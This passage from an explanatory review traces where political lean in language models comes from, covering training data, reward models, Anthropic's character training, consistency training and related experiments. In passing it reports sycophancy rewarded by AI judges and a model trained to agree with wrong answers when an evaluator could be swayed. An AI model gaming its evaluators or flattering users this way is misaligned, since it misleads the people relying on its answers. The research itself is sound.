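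The experiment shows that identical labels can produce reward models with different values. A left-leaning reward model is therefore weak evidence of left-leaning labels, and this applies to the open reward models that favoured left-leaning statements. The base model can also influence the final policy, both by shaping the reward model's scores and by serving as the policy's starting point, which the KL penalty discourages the policy from leaving.

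### Political content in the training data

If the lean comes from pre-training, it should be present in the pre-training text. In *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025) looked for it in the training data of the OLMo models, which the developers release in full. The study first covered OLMo 2 and now centres on OLMo 3.

Language models sorted large samples of documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in four pre-training collections, 6.3 to 1 in the demonstrations and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. The later stages contained less political text, about 2.5% of documents compared with 5.4% in pre-training, but that text was more one-sided.

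Ceron and colleagues checked the imbalance by counting documents from news outlets with a known slant, and 80% to 86% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list were classed as left-leaning, so the figure would have been 79% even if every outlet had supplied the same number of documents. But the classifier mislabelled many left-leaning articles as neutral in validation tests, so the true imbalance may be larger than reported.

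They then compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, including migration, environmental protection and the welfare state. For each issue they measured how far the documents supported or opposed a policy, and how far the model did. The correlation between the two was high at every stage of OLMo 3:

| Model | Data it was compared with | Correlation | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
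| OLMo 3 base | Main pre-training data | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 base | Late pre-training data | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon base | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia base | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The OLMo 3 base model favoured the left-leaning side of most issues before any judge's label could affect it. Its stances kept the same direction through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, varying only in strength. This is the best evidence that a model's political pattern can be in place before preference training begins.

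However, the correlations cannot show which stage caused the pattern. The datasets all lean the same way on each issue, so a model that had learned all its stances in pre-training would also match the demonstrations and the preference data. Correlation also ignores the overall strength of the stances, so it would stay the same if DPO doubled the strength of each one. The figures of 0.96 and 0.93 therefore do not measure how far left or right the model moved between the supervised and DPO stages.

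The 4.5 to 1 ratio does not show where the lean comes from either, because it describes the texts in the preference data, not which responses the labeller preferred. The labels could lean much less than the texts do, or even lean the opposite way.

Only some of those labels came from a judge. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' technical report, describes two kinds of pair in the Instruct model's preference data. For one kind, a language model judged the responses. For the other, the developers used models of different ability to produce a better and a worse response, so they knew the winner without a judge. They had used an UltraFeedback-style judge for OLMo 2, and Ceron and colleagues report very similar political patterns in the two models. This suggests that how the developers made the labels did not matter much, although the models differ in many other ways.

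If web text leans left, a judge and a policy could share that lean because both learned from such text, even if nothing passed through the labels. Most judges learned from much the same kind of text as the models they train, and the four pre-training collections correlated with one another at 0.96 on average.

### Reward models trained only on facts

In the main experiment on truthfulness, Fulay and colleagues trained their own reward models and also tested ready-made ones. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models, on each of four datasets to score true statements above false ones. The datasets covered claims about Wikipedia subjects, science questions, questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. This training used no preference labels from people or AI judges.

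Eleven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset favoured the left-leaning side on average when scoring the matched political statements in TwinViews. The larger models usually leaned further left.

Fulay and colleagues checked whether the facts were political by searching the datasets for political keywords and reviewing the matches by hand. About 2% of the misconceptions dataset was political, and less than 1% of each of the others. The science questions included 35 examples about climate change. A second search, in which GPT-3.5 read 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found little political content. They removed the political examples before training the reward models behind the 11-out-of-12 result.

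Style could also explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used more words like "not", a reward model could learn to mark down both. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. It reproduced the political pattern on the GPT-4 and Gemini statements, so style may explain the lean there, but not on the other three datasets.

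They left the cause open. The work of Christian and colleagues suggests that the reward models may have inherited the lean from Pythia rather than acquired it by learning to prefer true statements. Training the same models on the same statements with the true and false labels shuffled would be one way to test this. If the lean remained, it would have to come from the base model or the training procedure. If it vanished, learning to prefer true statements would be the likelier cause.

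The differences between topics also fit poorly with the idea that the reward models leaned left because the left agrees more often with scientists. If that were the reason, the gap should be especially wide on climate change. The regression implies that it was widest on labour unions, where right-leaning statements scored about 0.23 points lower. They scored only 0.07 points lower on climate change, and 0.15 points higher on the death penalty. A dataset of basic facts cannot settle whether unions are good for workers or bad for business.

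### Is a left lean inevitable?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, goes much further and argues that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. The argument combines the standard aim of making models helpful, harmless and honest with several claims about what harmlessness and honesty involve.

One argument is that harmlessness embodies progressive values. Developers train models to avoid hate speech, harassment and exclusion, and to counteract historical prejudice. Hagendorff says these aims rest on harm avoidance and fairness, the moral concerns that liberals emphasize most. This plausibly describes many developers' guidelines, but people on the left and the right both want to avoid harm and disagree about what counts as harm. Someone who believes a fetus is a person sees abortion as a grave harm, and a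 model trained on that view of harm would lean right on the issue. The lean would then come from the developer's choice of guidelines, which could have been different.

According to Hagendorff, the guidelines omit conservative concerns such as loyalty, authority and sanctity, so nothing balances the progressive ones. A model with no instruction to respect tradition will not give tradition special weight, but it won't necessarily argue against it. A developer can also tell a model to present both sides of a moral dispute and endorse neither, which requires no list of conservative virtues.

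The argument from honesty is that a truthful model follows the best evidence, while people on the far right more often reject the expert consensus on climate change and vaccines, so correcting those errors makes the model look left-wing. This is convincing for factual disputes, and a developer shouldn't make a model less accurate to make it seem balanced. But it only explains why the model disagrees with people who deny the facts. A conservative who accepts that the climate is warming can still oppose a carbon tax, and honesty gives the model no reason to disagree.

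Hagendorff suggests that models lean left because they acknowledge scientific consensus on subjects like climate and public health, and cites the truthfulness experiment as support. The small gap on climate change and the large one on unions count against this explanation.

There is also some direct evidence that training a chatbot to be harmless and honest doesn't have to push it to the left. *Only a Little to the Left* found that GPT-3.5 leaned clearly left while GPT-4 was fairly close to the centre. OpenAI trained both with those goals, and GPT-4 was the more capable model. If the goals forced a model to the left, it is hard to see why GPT-4 would lean less.

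The article also defends the lean on moral grounds. It cites research linking left-led governments to lower inequality, better public health and less militarization, and concludes that an ethics of harm avoidance favours the left. These links are correlations, and a reader who cares more about economic growth or military deterrence would compare other outcomes. Justifying the lean also would not explain where it came from.

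A weaker version of the argument still holds despite these objections. The usual guidelines for harmlessness probably push models somewhat to the left. If so, studies of transfer that compare two judges following the same guideline would not reveal its effect. The lean would have come through AI labels, but from the guideline rather than from the judge's own politics.

### Base models and their tuned versions

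The main evidence against a pre-training origin comes from comparing base models with versions tuned to follow instructions. *Only a Little to the Left* tested 11 models on 89 political statements, using three wordings of each statement and up to ten ways of introducing it. The base models scored around zero overall. The tuned versions were further left than the base versions in all three families that had both (Falcon, Llama and Mistral).

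*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) similarly found that geopolitical bias entered after pre-training. It compared the base and chat versions of seven models from American, French and Chinese labs, using multiple-choice questions in English, French and Chinese. The study challenges the general assumption that models simply inherit the slant of their data, although geopolitical bias is not the same as a left–right lean.

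Barmettler offers a less direct argument. Chinese and Western models give similar political answers when prompted in German, which seems surprising if pre-training data were responsible, since the labs presumably trained on different text. But the labs may well have used largely the same German websites. This is more likely given that Ceron and colleagues found strong agreement between separate collections of web text.

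These results are good evidence that tuning can change a model's politics, but they don't show that AI labels caused the change. The tuned models went through several kinds of training. Meta, for example, tuned Llama 3.1 with several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO. Other developers use human labels, AI labels or both. Comparing the first and last versions of a model shows only the combined effect of all of these.

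A base model's political position is also hard to measure. A base model continues text and often fails to answer the question, which biases its score towards the centre. Suppose a base model would score −0.4 if all its answers made sense, but half of them are random. Random answers agree and disagree equally often, so the measured score would be −0.2. Tuning the model to answer coherently would then appear to move it left by 0.2, even if its politics had not changed.

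Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, found signs of a left lean in base models. They scored near the centre on three political orientation tests but leaned mildly left on three other measures: their phrasing was closer to that of Democrats in Congress than Republicans, their policy recommendations were mostly left-leaning, and they wrote more positively about left-of-centre public figures. Rozado suggests that incoherent answers may have added noise to the orientation tests, though they may also have distorted the other measures. The chatbots leaned further left than the base models on the orientation tests and on the other three measures.

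The wording of the prompt can even change which way a base model leans. In *Only a Little to the Left*, one Llama 2 base model leaned moderately left when prompted for its opinion and strongly right when prompted with "Please respond to the provided statement." Studies have variously found base models to be on the right (in the original OpinionQA work, as Fulay and colleagues describe it), at the centre, mildly left, and, for OLMo 3, left on most issues. This disagreement about the starting point makes it difficult to tell how far tuning shifted a model's lean.

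An average near zero can also hide strong positions that cancel out. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 unfinished sentences. The base model wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" but that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The Instruct model gave balanced summaries on every political prompt. Positions can cancel out in tuned models too. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that many apparently moderate models held strongly liberal positions on some topics and strongly conservative ones on others.

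Tam suggests that the left lean of tuned models may come from tests that make them choose between "agree" and "disagree". A model that would normally explain both sides has to pick one, and its choices may match what the test counts as left. This may explain part of the lean on such tests. It cannot explain all of the lean in tuned models, because the models in *Only a Little to the Left* answered almost all the prompts in their own words, and three of Rozado's four measures used free text.

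Tam found that the Instruct model still had a pattern of activity that separates Republicans' language from Democrats', although the model's scores on it varied much less from prompt to prompt than the base model's. Earlier work had shown that artificially strengthening this pattern makes the Instruct model write more partisan text. In this model at least, tuning seems to have changed how political knowledge affects the output without erasing that knowledge.

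### Demonstrations or preference labels?

Researchers have to measure the model between stages to learn which part of tuning matters. Vo, Dang and colleagues did this for OLMo 3 in *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), though they tested arbitrary choices instead of politics. They asked the model thousands of questions such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" and noted when it kept giving the same answer. They then put each question in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, to see whether the model still favoured that answer.

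Favourites that survived rewording were mostly in place early. They appeared on 9.8% of questions after pre-training, 10.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 12.6% at the end of training. Favourites that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 25.0% and then 38.9% over the same stages. If political opinions behave the same way, both sides of the debate could be partly right, with pre-training supplying the stable leanings and later training adding many that show up only under particular wordings. This is only an analogy, because butterflies are not a contested subject on which developers try to influence the answers.

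Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied political topics directly and measured the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training separately. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and tested them during training with 550 questions on 11 subjects, including immigration, abortion and climate change. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

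The demonstrations had a large and rapid effect. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, became 15 points more supportive of immigration. Both results reflected the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

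The WildChat answers came from an AI model, so training on them can also pass that model's political lean to another model, even when the first isn't used as a judge. A developer who checked only the judge for political lean would miss this.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with two popular datasets, the AI-labelled UltraFeedback and Anthropic's human-labelled comparisons, and concluded that it changed the models' stances very little. That is a fair summary of the DPO results for support, which on UltraFeedback rose by 7 points on abortion, 2 on immigration and 1 on climate action. But it understates some other results, such as those from SimPO, a method related to DPO that doesn't use a reference model. With SimPO, support rose by 11, 18 and 27 points on the same topics, mostly in place of neutral answers.

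Those increases are in the direction expected from a left-leaning judge, but they do not establish that the lean came from the judge. No second judge labelled the same pairs for comparison, and the size of the effect depended heavily on the algorithm, even with the same labels. With DPO, opposition to immigration and climate action rose by 10 points each, more than support did. A general preference for firm answers over neutral ones could explain that, whatever the judge's politics.

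Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected responses in the two datasets usually took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone and style. A judge's political preferences can have little effect on the choice between such responses, which may be why demonstrations mattered more. The result depends on the pairs, because DPO moved the models' stances much further when the researchers built pairs whose responses took opposite sides.

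## The case that written criteria can override a judge's lean

Without a neutrality criterion, a judge has to rely on its own standard for a better response. The third view is that the developer can supply that standard in writing. Teachers with strong political opinions can mark essays fairly when a mark scheme gives points for evidence and structure and none for the conclusion. Similarly, a left-leaning judge might train an even-handed policy if a neutrality criterion settles the cases its lean would otherwise decide.

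This view assumes that the judge, whatever its opinions, applies the criterion as written, and that the criterion itself does not favour one side.

### Training towards written traits

Anthropic has trained its models this way since early 2024. *Claude's Character* (2024) describes the method, which the company calls character training. Researchers write a list of traits they want the model to have. Claude then writes user messages that bear on a trait, such as questions about values, and produces several responses to each message with the traits in view. Finally, Claude acts as judge and ranks its own responses by how well they fit the written traits, and a reward model learns from the rankings. No person labels the responses, although researchers check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

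Anthropic has published some of the political traits. One begins "I try to discuss political topics as objectively and fairly as possible". Another is to give answers from which a reader could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". A third is to respect "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". The last partly addresses Hagendorff's complaint that the usual guidelines leave out conservative concerns, since a developer who notices such a gap can fill it.

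The traits Anthropic chose for Claude mostly describe how to conduct a discussion, not what to believe. Anthropic considered training Claude to hold "middle" views and decided against it, because centrism is also a single political view. It also decided against training Claude to deny having opinions. Models pick up leanings throughout training, so a denial would make Claude seem more objective than it is.

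Anthropic's models score highly for even-handedness on its paired-prompts test. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Anthropic tested both models without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places before a conversation), so the improvement came from the model itself. Most of the gain was on requests for humorous political stories and for help persuading someone of a position. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a further small gain over Opus 5.

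The latest even-handedness score is 99%, for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site also tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 mirror-image prompt pairs of its own, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated the two models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them.

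These scores are what we would expect if written traits work, but they don't isolate the traits' effect, because none is compared with the score of a model that Anthropic trained without the traits. In Anthropic's November 2025 test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and xAI's Grok 4 (96%) scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.1 (95%) and Sonnet 4.5 (94%), so other developers had reached a similar level, presumably without Anthropic's list. The scores also depend somewhat on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

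### A reward that peaks in the middle

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, offers a more exact criterion, with measurements before and after training. The researchers wanted to reduce what they call covert political bias, in which a model takes no open position but treats the two sides differently. For example, when asked for the same kind of criticism of Islam and of Christianity, GPT-5.5 declined to attack Islam as a whole and attributed harms to particular laws and extremist movements. For Christianity, it listed harms under ten numbered headings, with little separation between the religion and its institutions. Either answer might seem acceptable on its own, and the slant is visible only when the two are compared.

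The researchers catalogued 38 techniques that produce this kind of slant, including adding caveats to only one side's claims and blaming one side's failures on character but the other's on circumstances.

Their method, Political Consistency Training, uses GRPO to train Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses two sets of instructions, each with its own set of about 500 prompts.

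As the helpfulness judge, Gemini scores answers to one-sided requests to say how good or how bad X is, where X may be a left-wing or right-wing policy, movement or figure. It scores each answer from 0 to 5, and a table converts the score into a reward. Gibberish gets −4, a refusal or a "both sides have a point" evasion usually gets −2, and a confident answer without specific evidence gets −0.5. An answer gets the top reward of +2 if it makes the requested case with evidence, in a measured tone, and shows awareness of strong counterarguments.

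As the sentiment judge, Gemini scores answers to open requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". The criterion defines balance by example. For every topic, the researchers had Gemini write two anchor responses in advance, one slanted left and one slanted right. They instructed it to act as a secret activist for one side who appears neutral and makes no false claims. The judge reads both anchors, the list of techniques and the policy's answer, then scores the answer from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor). A score of 3 means balanced and receives the highest reward.

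If that were the whole reward, the policy could earn it by saying almost nothing. The judge therefore also gives the answer a second helpfulness score from 0 to 2, and the reward is a product:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{bias}}(b) \times r_{\text{aux}}(h)$$

Here $b$ is the position between the anchors and $h$ is the second helpfulness score. The table gives the reward for every combination.

| Position between the anchors | Says almost nothing (h = 0) | Has substance but sits on the fence (h = 1) | Has evidence and a real conclusion (h = 2) |
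|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5, strongly slanted | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 or 4, somewhat slanted | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 3, balanced | 0 | 4 | 12 |

Suppose the request is "Tell me about the minimum wage". The policy cites studies of pay and employment and concludes that moderate increases do more good than harm in high-wage cities, but it mentions small firms' costs only briefly near the end. The judge rates this 2, somewhat left-wing, which is worth 2 points. The evidence and the real conclusion are worth 3, so the reward is 2 × 3 = 6. A version that covered firms' costs fairly and reached a qualified conclusion would score 4 × 3 = 12. If that balanced version ended with "the debate continues" instead of a conclusion, it would score 4 × 1 = 4, and a short encyclopedia-style entry would score 0.

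Adding the two parts would not have worked as well, because a balanced answer that says almost nothing would score 4 (4 + 0), the same as a strongly slanted answer with a real conclusion (1 + 3). Multiplying them gives the slanted answer 3 and the empty one 0.

GRPO then compares the answers within a group. For the four minimum-wage answers, with rewards of 6, 12, 4 and 0, the advantages are about +0.1, +1.5, −0.3 and −1.3. Training most strongly favours the balanced answer that gives a verdict. The slightly slanted one becomes a little more likely until better answers raise the group's average.

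### How a midpoint limits the judge's influence

Because this reward peaks in the middle, a judge's lean matters only if it changes where the judge places the middle. A judge that simply prefers left-leaning answers, by contrast, keeps rewarding the policy for moving left.

Suppose slant runs from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the judge places every answer 2 points too far right. An answer at −2 then looks balanced and earns the full 12 points. The policy ends up leaning left, but only to about −2, because moving further left would lower its reward. An error has no effect if it is too small to move an answer to a different step on the five-point scale.

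The best theoretical reason to expect a precise criterion to work better than a vague one is that it leaves less to the judge's discretion. A trait such as "discuss politics fairly" leaves the judge to decide what counts as fair. With two anchor texts, the judge only has to decide where an answer falls between them.

### What the training changed

Phan and colleagues tested the model on 50 pairs of opposed subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, with 20 requests for each pair. GPT-5.5, which was not the judge that had supplied the rewards, graded the responses. Sentiment consistency measures how evenly the model writes about the two subjects in a pair, and helpfulness consistency measures how fully it does what the user asked.

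| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the training judge | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The gain in sentiment consistency is large, but considerable bias remains. The grader gave each pair of answers 0 for no bias, 1 for slight bias or 2 for frequent bias. If the percentages convert these scores in the obvious way, the average fell from about 1.6 to about 0.8, so the trained model is still close to slightly biased on a typical pair. Grok 4.1 Fast was also more consistent than the trained model on two of the five wordings tested.

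"Helpfulness consistency" is a slightly misleading name, because the grader scores each answer separately and the result is the average. A model that helped the left fully and the right not at all would get 50%. The rise to 95.1% therefore mainly shows that the model became more willing to argue whichever case the user requested. An average that high also limits favouritism, since the two sides' scores can differ by at most about 10 points.

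Three graders other than Gemini also found clear gains, which makes it less likely that the trained model had only learned to meet Gemini's particular standards. Sentiment consistency rose from 17.4% to 56.6% when Gemini graded it, slightly less than when GPT-5.5 did. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the trained model the lowest score, 45.2%, up from 20.6%. However, all the graders used the same list of 38 techniques as the training judge, so their agreement shows that the model learned this particular standard of fairness, which other people might not share.

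The improvement carried over to tests with other standards. On Anthropic's paired prompts, Qwen3-14B went from 82% to 98%. Another test measured how much the model valued the lives of people with different political views compared with those of moderates, based on its choices between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from each group. The valuations typically differed from equality by a factor of about 28 before training and about 5 afterwards, which is still very unequal.

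The model's own policy preferences also changed, although the reward did not target them. The researchers measured these preferences with the forced-choice method from *Utility Engineering* and placed the results on an axis derived from 38 simulated politicians and party platforms. Negative numbers are on the Democratic side. Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. Qwen3-14B moved from −8.1 to −5.0, more than a third of the way to zero, although the position of zero depends on which politicians the researchers included.

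Claude Opus 4.7 also scored −5.0. It scored 95% on Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, so a model can help both sides about equally and still lean left when it has to choose a policy. The −5.0 may understate Opus 4.7's lean, because the model sometimes refused to choose and the researchers counted each refusal as an even split.

### Did the criterion override Gemini's lean?

The best evidence that the written criteria overrode the judge's lean is that the trained model outscored its judge. GPT-5.5 gave Gemini, the judge, 40.5% for sentiment consistency and gave the Qwen model trained on Gemini's judgments 61.5%. If a model simply took on its judge's habits, Qwen should have scored close to Gemini. Gemini was evidently able to reward answers for meeting a standard that its own answers don't meet.

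Some of Gemini's lean could still have passed on, because sentiment consistency measures how unequal two answers are but not which side benefits. The policy axis is the natural place to look for a direction, but the researchers left Gemini out of it because it refused almost all of the closest choices.

We therefore can't tell what caused Qwen's move from −8.1 to −5.0. If Gemini's own position is around zero or further right, either the criterion or Gemini's influence may have moved Qwen towards the centre. If Gemini is at about −5, Qwen may have moved to its judge's position, which would be transfer even though the result looks more neutral. The helpfulness training could also have shifted Qwen's choices by giving it practice at arguing for right-wing positions.

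A second training run with a different judge would separate these possibilities. On the same axis, GPT-5.5 is at −8.0 and Grok 4.3 at +3.0. If Qwen ended up at about −5 with either as judge, the criterion would have overridden an 11-point difference in the judges' lean. If the two trained models ended up several points apart, the gap between them would be transfer. Phan and colleagues report that a stronger training judge reduces covert bias more, but they compare judges by ability, not by political lean.

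### How a lean can return through the anchors

The main objection to the method is that the anchors now shape the policy as the judge's opinions did before, and a language model wrote them. Phan and colleagues raise this objection themselves. If the anchors are lopsided, the policy learns to treat their midpoint as balanced.

On the scale from −10 to +10, anchors at −8 and +8 have a midpoint of 0. If the model that writes the anchors tends to avoid arguing for the right and produces a right anchor at only +2, the midpoint shifts to −3. Even a judge with no lean of its own would then train the policy to write left-leaning answers.

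The researchers' audit of four possible anchor writers shows that this worry is realistic. Each model wrote both anchors for every topic, and a judge rated how clearly the two differed. A pair counted as usable if the difference was moderate or strong.

| Anchor writer | Usable pairs | Strongly different pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 94.4% |
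| GPT-5.5 | 44.6% | 11.7% |

More than half of GPT-5.5's pairs were nearly or completely indistinguishable. GPT-5.5 also refused or argued the opposite side on 1.9% of the right-wing anchors, mostly on topics of race and identity, and on none of the left-wing ones. A developer who picked it without checking would have trained against a very poor measure.

The audit checked that Gemini's left and right anchors differed from each other and that each slanted in the intended direction, but not that they were equally far from the centre. A pair at −8 and +2 could well pass, since the two texts would be easy to tell apart. The auditor was also a language model, and the researchers have not tried anchors that people wrote and labelled.

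Even with fair anchors, the judge has to estimate the midpoint between them. The judges in *PoliticsBench* placed a balanced text left of centre on average. Anchors should reduce errors of this kind, but in Political Consistency Training, Gemini both wrote the anchors and judged the answers. If Gemini treats a mildly left-wing framing as neutral, it might do so in both roles, and the anchors would then not correct its judgments. The midpoint between two parties may also not be the right target.

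### Instructing the model instead of training it

A developer could skip the training and tell the finished model to be even-handed. Phan and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.7, using the political instructions from Anthropic's website. Sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The average of the two barely changed, from 51.8% to 51.6%. Training had raised both scores for Qwen.

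The fall in helpfulness partly reflects how the grader defines it. Anthropic instructs Claude to end a one-sided piece by presenting opposing perspectives, but the helpfulness grader marks an answer down for discussing opposing views at length. Claude therefore lost marks under the grader's written standard of fairness for following Anthropic's.

The comparison is also between different models. The researchers did not report how Qwen3-14B performs with the same instructions, so we don't know how much of its improvement a prompt could have achieved. Still, the result suggests that an instruction alone tends to make a model more balanced but also more cautious, and that a reward can penalize the caution directly.

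### Criteria with adjustable weights

Another way to make a criterion explicit is to split it into many small ones. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Claude's constitution, Anthropic's long statement of how Claude should behave, into 329 separately scored items. One measures how much an answer argues for liberal positions and another how much it argues for conservative ones. The reward is a weighted sum:

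$$r(y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(y)$$

Here $s_k$ is the answer's score on item $k$ and $w_k$ is that item's weight. To find starting weights, the researchers had a model rank answers using the constitution, then fitted the weights that best reproduced those rankings. They used 89 of the items, mostly those on which the answers varied.

They then raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, without changing the prompts, the candidate answers or the other weights. For each prompt they picked the highest-scoring answer and trained the model to imitate it. They did this with Google's Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, each of which scored the answers for its own training. All three moved right as the adjustment grew, including on topics left out of the training. Gemma and Qwen covered at least the full range of political lean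 that the researchers found among existing models.

Each model's judge stayed the same throughout this experiment, so the change in politics came entirely from the criterion. This strongly supports the claim that what a developer tells the system to reward can matter a great deal. The experiment does not show how much the judge would matter under a fixed criterion.

The same study also has evidence against relying on written principles alone. Claude's constitution discourages sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them. But when Gemma ranked answers using the constitution, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so its labels rewarded the behaviour. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Each model ranked its own set of answers, which may explain part of the difference. Still, three judges using the same constitution produced three different incentives,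 and the same could happen with a political principle.

Separate weights at least let the developer see and correct such a problem before training. Suppose a judge's labels lead to a weight of 0.3 on liberal argument and 0.1 on conservative argument. An answer that scores 3 for liberal argument and 1 for conservative argument gets a total of 1.0, while an answer with the reverse scores gets 0.6. If the developer sets both weights to 0.2, each answer gets 0.8.

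Some biases may not get into the weights. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up much of the bias, while those trained with the itemized reward changed little. The items could record that a model treated men and women differently, but not which group benefited, so the reward had no direct way to learn the stereotype.

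Political lean would not get the same protection, because the list scores liberal and conservative argument separately. Slanted labels could therefore produce slanted weights, which the developer would have to notice and correct. The scores themselves could also have a subtler lean. If the judge rates left-leaning answers as more accurate than equally accurate right-leaning ones, giving the two political items equal weight will not correct the bias. Raising the weight on helpfulness also made some of the models more liberal, especially Gemma, so a developer can't assume that only the political items affect a model's politics.

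### Labelling the slant instead of removing it

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, instead leave the slant in the training data and tell the model it is there.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered political requests from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The answers generally gave good help to the viewpoint's own side and poor help to the other. Llama 3.1 8B then learned to imitate them. In the version that gives the method its name, each training request carried a label describing the viewpoint behind the answer. At test time, the label described an unbiased evaluator, which had never appeared in training. The hope is that the model learns to adjust its slant to the label and can therefore produce an unbiased answer.

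On Anthropic's paired prompts, the model trained without labels was even-handed 49.8% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the model with labels. With randomly assigned labels, the figure was 49.4%, so the gain came from accurate information about the slant, not just from extra text in the prompt.

However, the original Llama model scored 82.0% with the same unbiased instruction and no slanted training. The slanted data had lowered the score by about 32 points, and accurate labels recovered 15 of them. Avoiding slanted data is therefore better where possible, and the method is for cases where it isn't. The original model refused more often, though, at 8.7% compared with 0.5%.

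Applying this to a slanted judge would take some changes, because the experiment used imitation instead of preference labels and its answers came from both sides of politics. If all the labels came from one judge with one lean, every description would be the same, and the model would have no variation to learn from. A developer could use several judges with different leans and describe each one, but would first have to measure those leans accurately.

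A second experiment by Harris and colleagues is closer to training with a judge, because it used reinforcement learning with a flawed reward. The model checked simple sums and was often rewarded for agreeing with a user's wrong answer. Each training prompt included a description of how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the test prompt described an evaluator that could not be swayed at all, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The model learned to use the description in six of the nine training runs.

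## How far politically slanted labels move a model

If judges pass on their lean, a policy trained with a left-leaning judge should end up further left than the same policy trained with a right-leaning one. No published study appears to have tested this by measuring the lean of two judges' labels, training a policy on each set and comparing the results. In the closest experiments, researchers choose how slanted the labels are instead of using a real judge, then measure how far the model moves.

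These experiments test one premise of the argument for transfer, that training makes a model follow its labels. They can show how a model's lean depends on the slant of its labels, but not how slanted a real judge's labels are.

In an early study, *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) used completely one-sided labels. They had Llama 3 70B write opposing answers to political requests, with posts from Truth Social and Reddit as starting points. In the right-leaning set of 2,800 pairs, the conservative answer was always the preferred one. For example, on a request about checking sources, the preferred answer relied on the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the rejected answer on the *New York Times* and the BBC. DPO on such pairs moved Llama 3 8B left or right as intended, and moved Mistral 7B right. The evidence came from the Political Compass Test and from GPT-4's scores for answers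 to five prompts, two of them identical. The study showed that preference labels can change a model's politics, but it did not test a milder slant.

### Twin models with opposite feedback

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, asked what would happen if Democrats and Republicans chose different chatbots and each chatbot learned from its own users. They trained two copies of the same model on feedback from simulated users, one from a group that was 90% Democrats and the other from a group that was 90% Republicans. Measuring transfer requires this kind of comparison between two training runs, though here the feedback came from simulated voters instead of AI judges.

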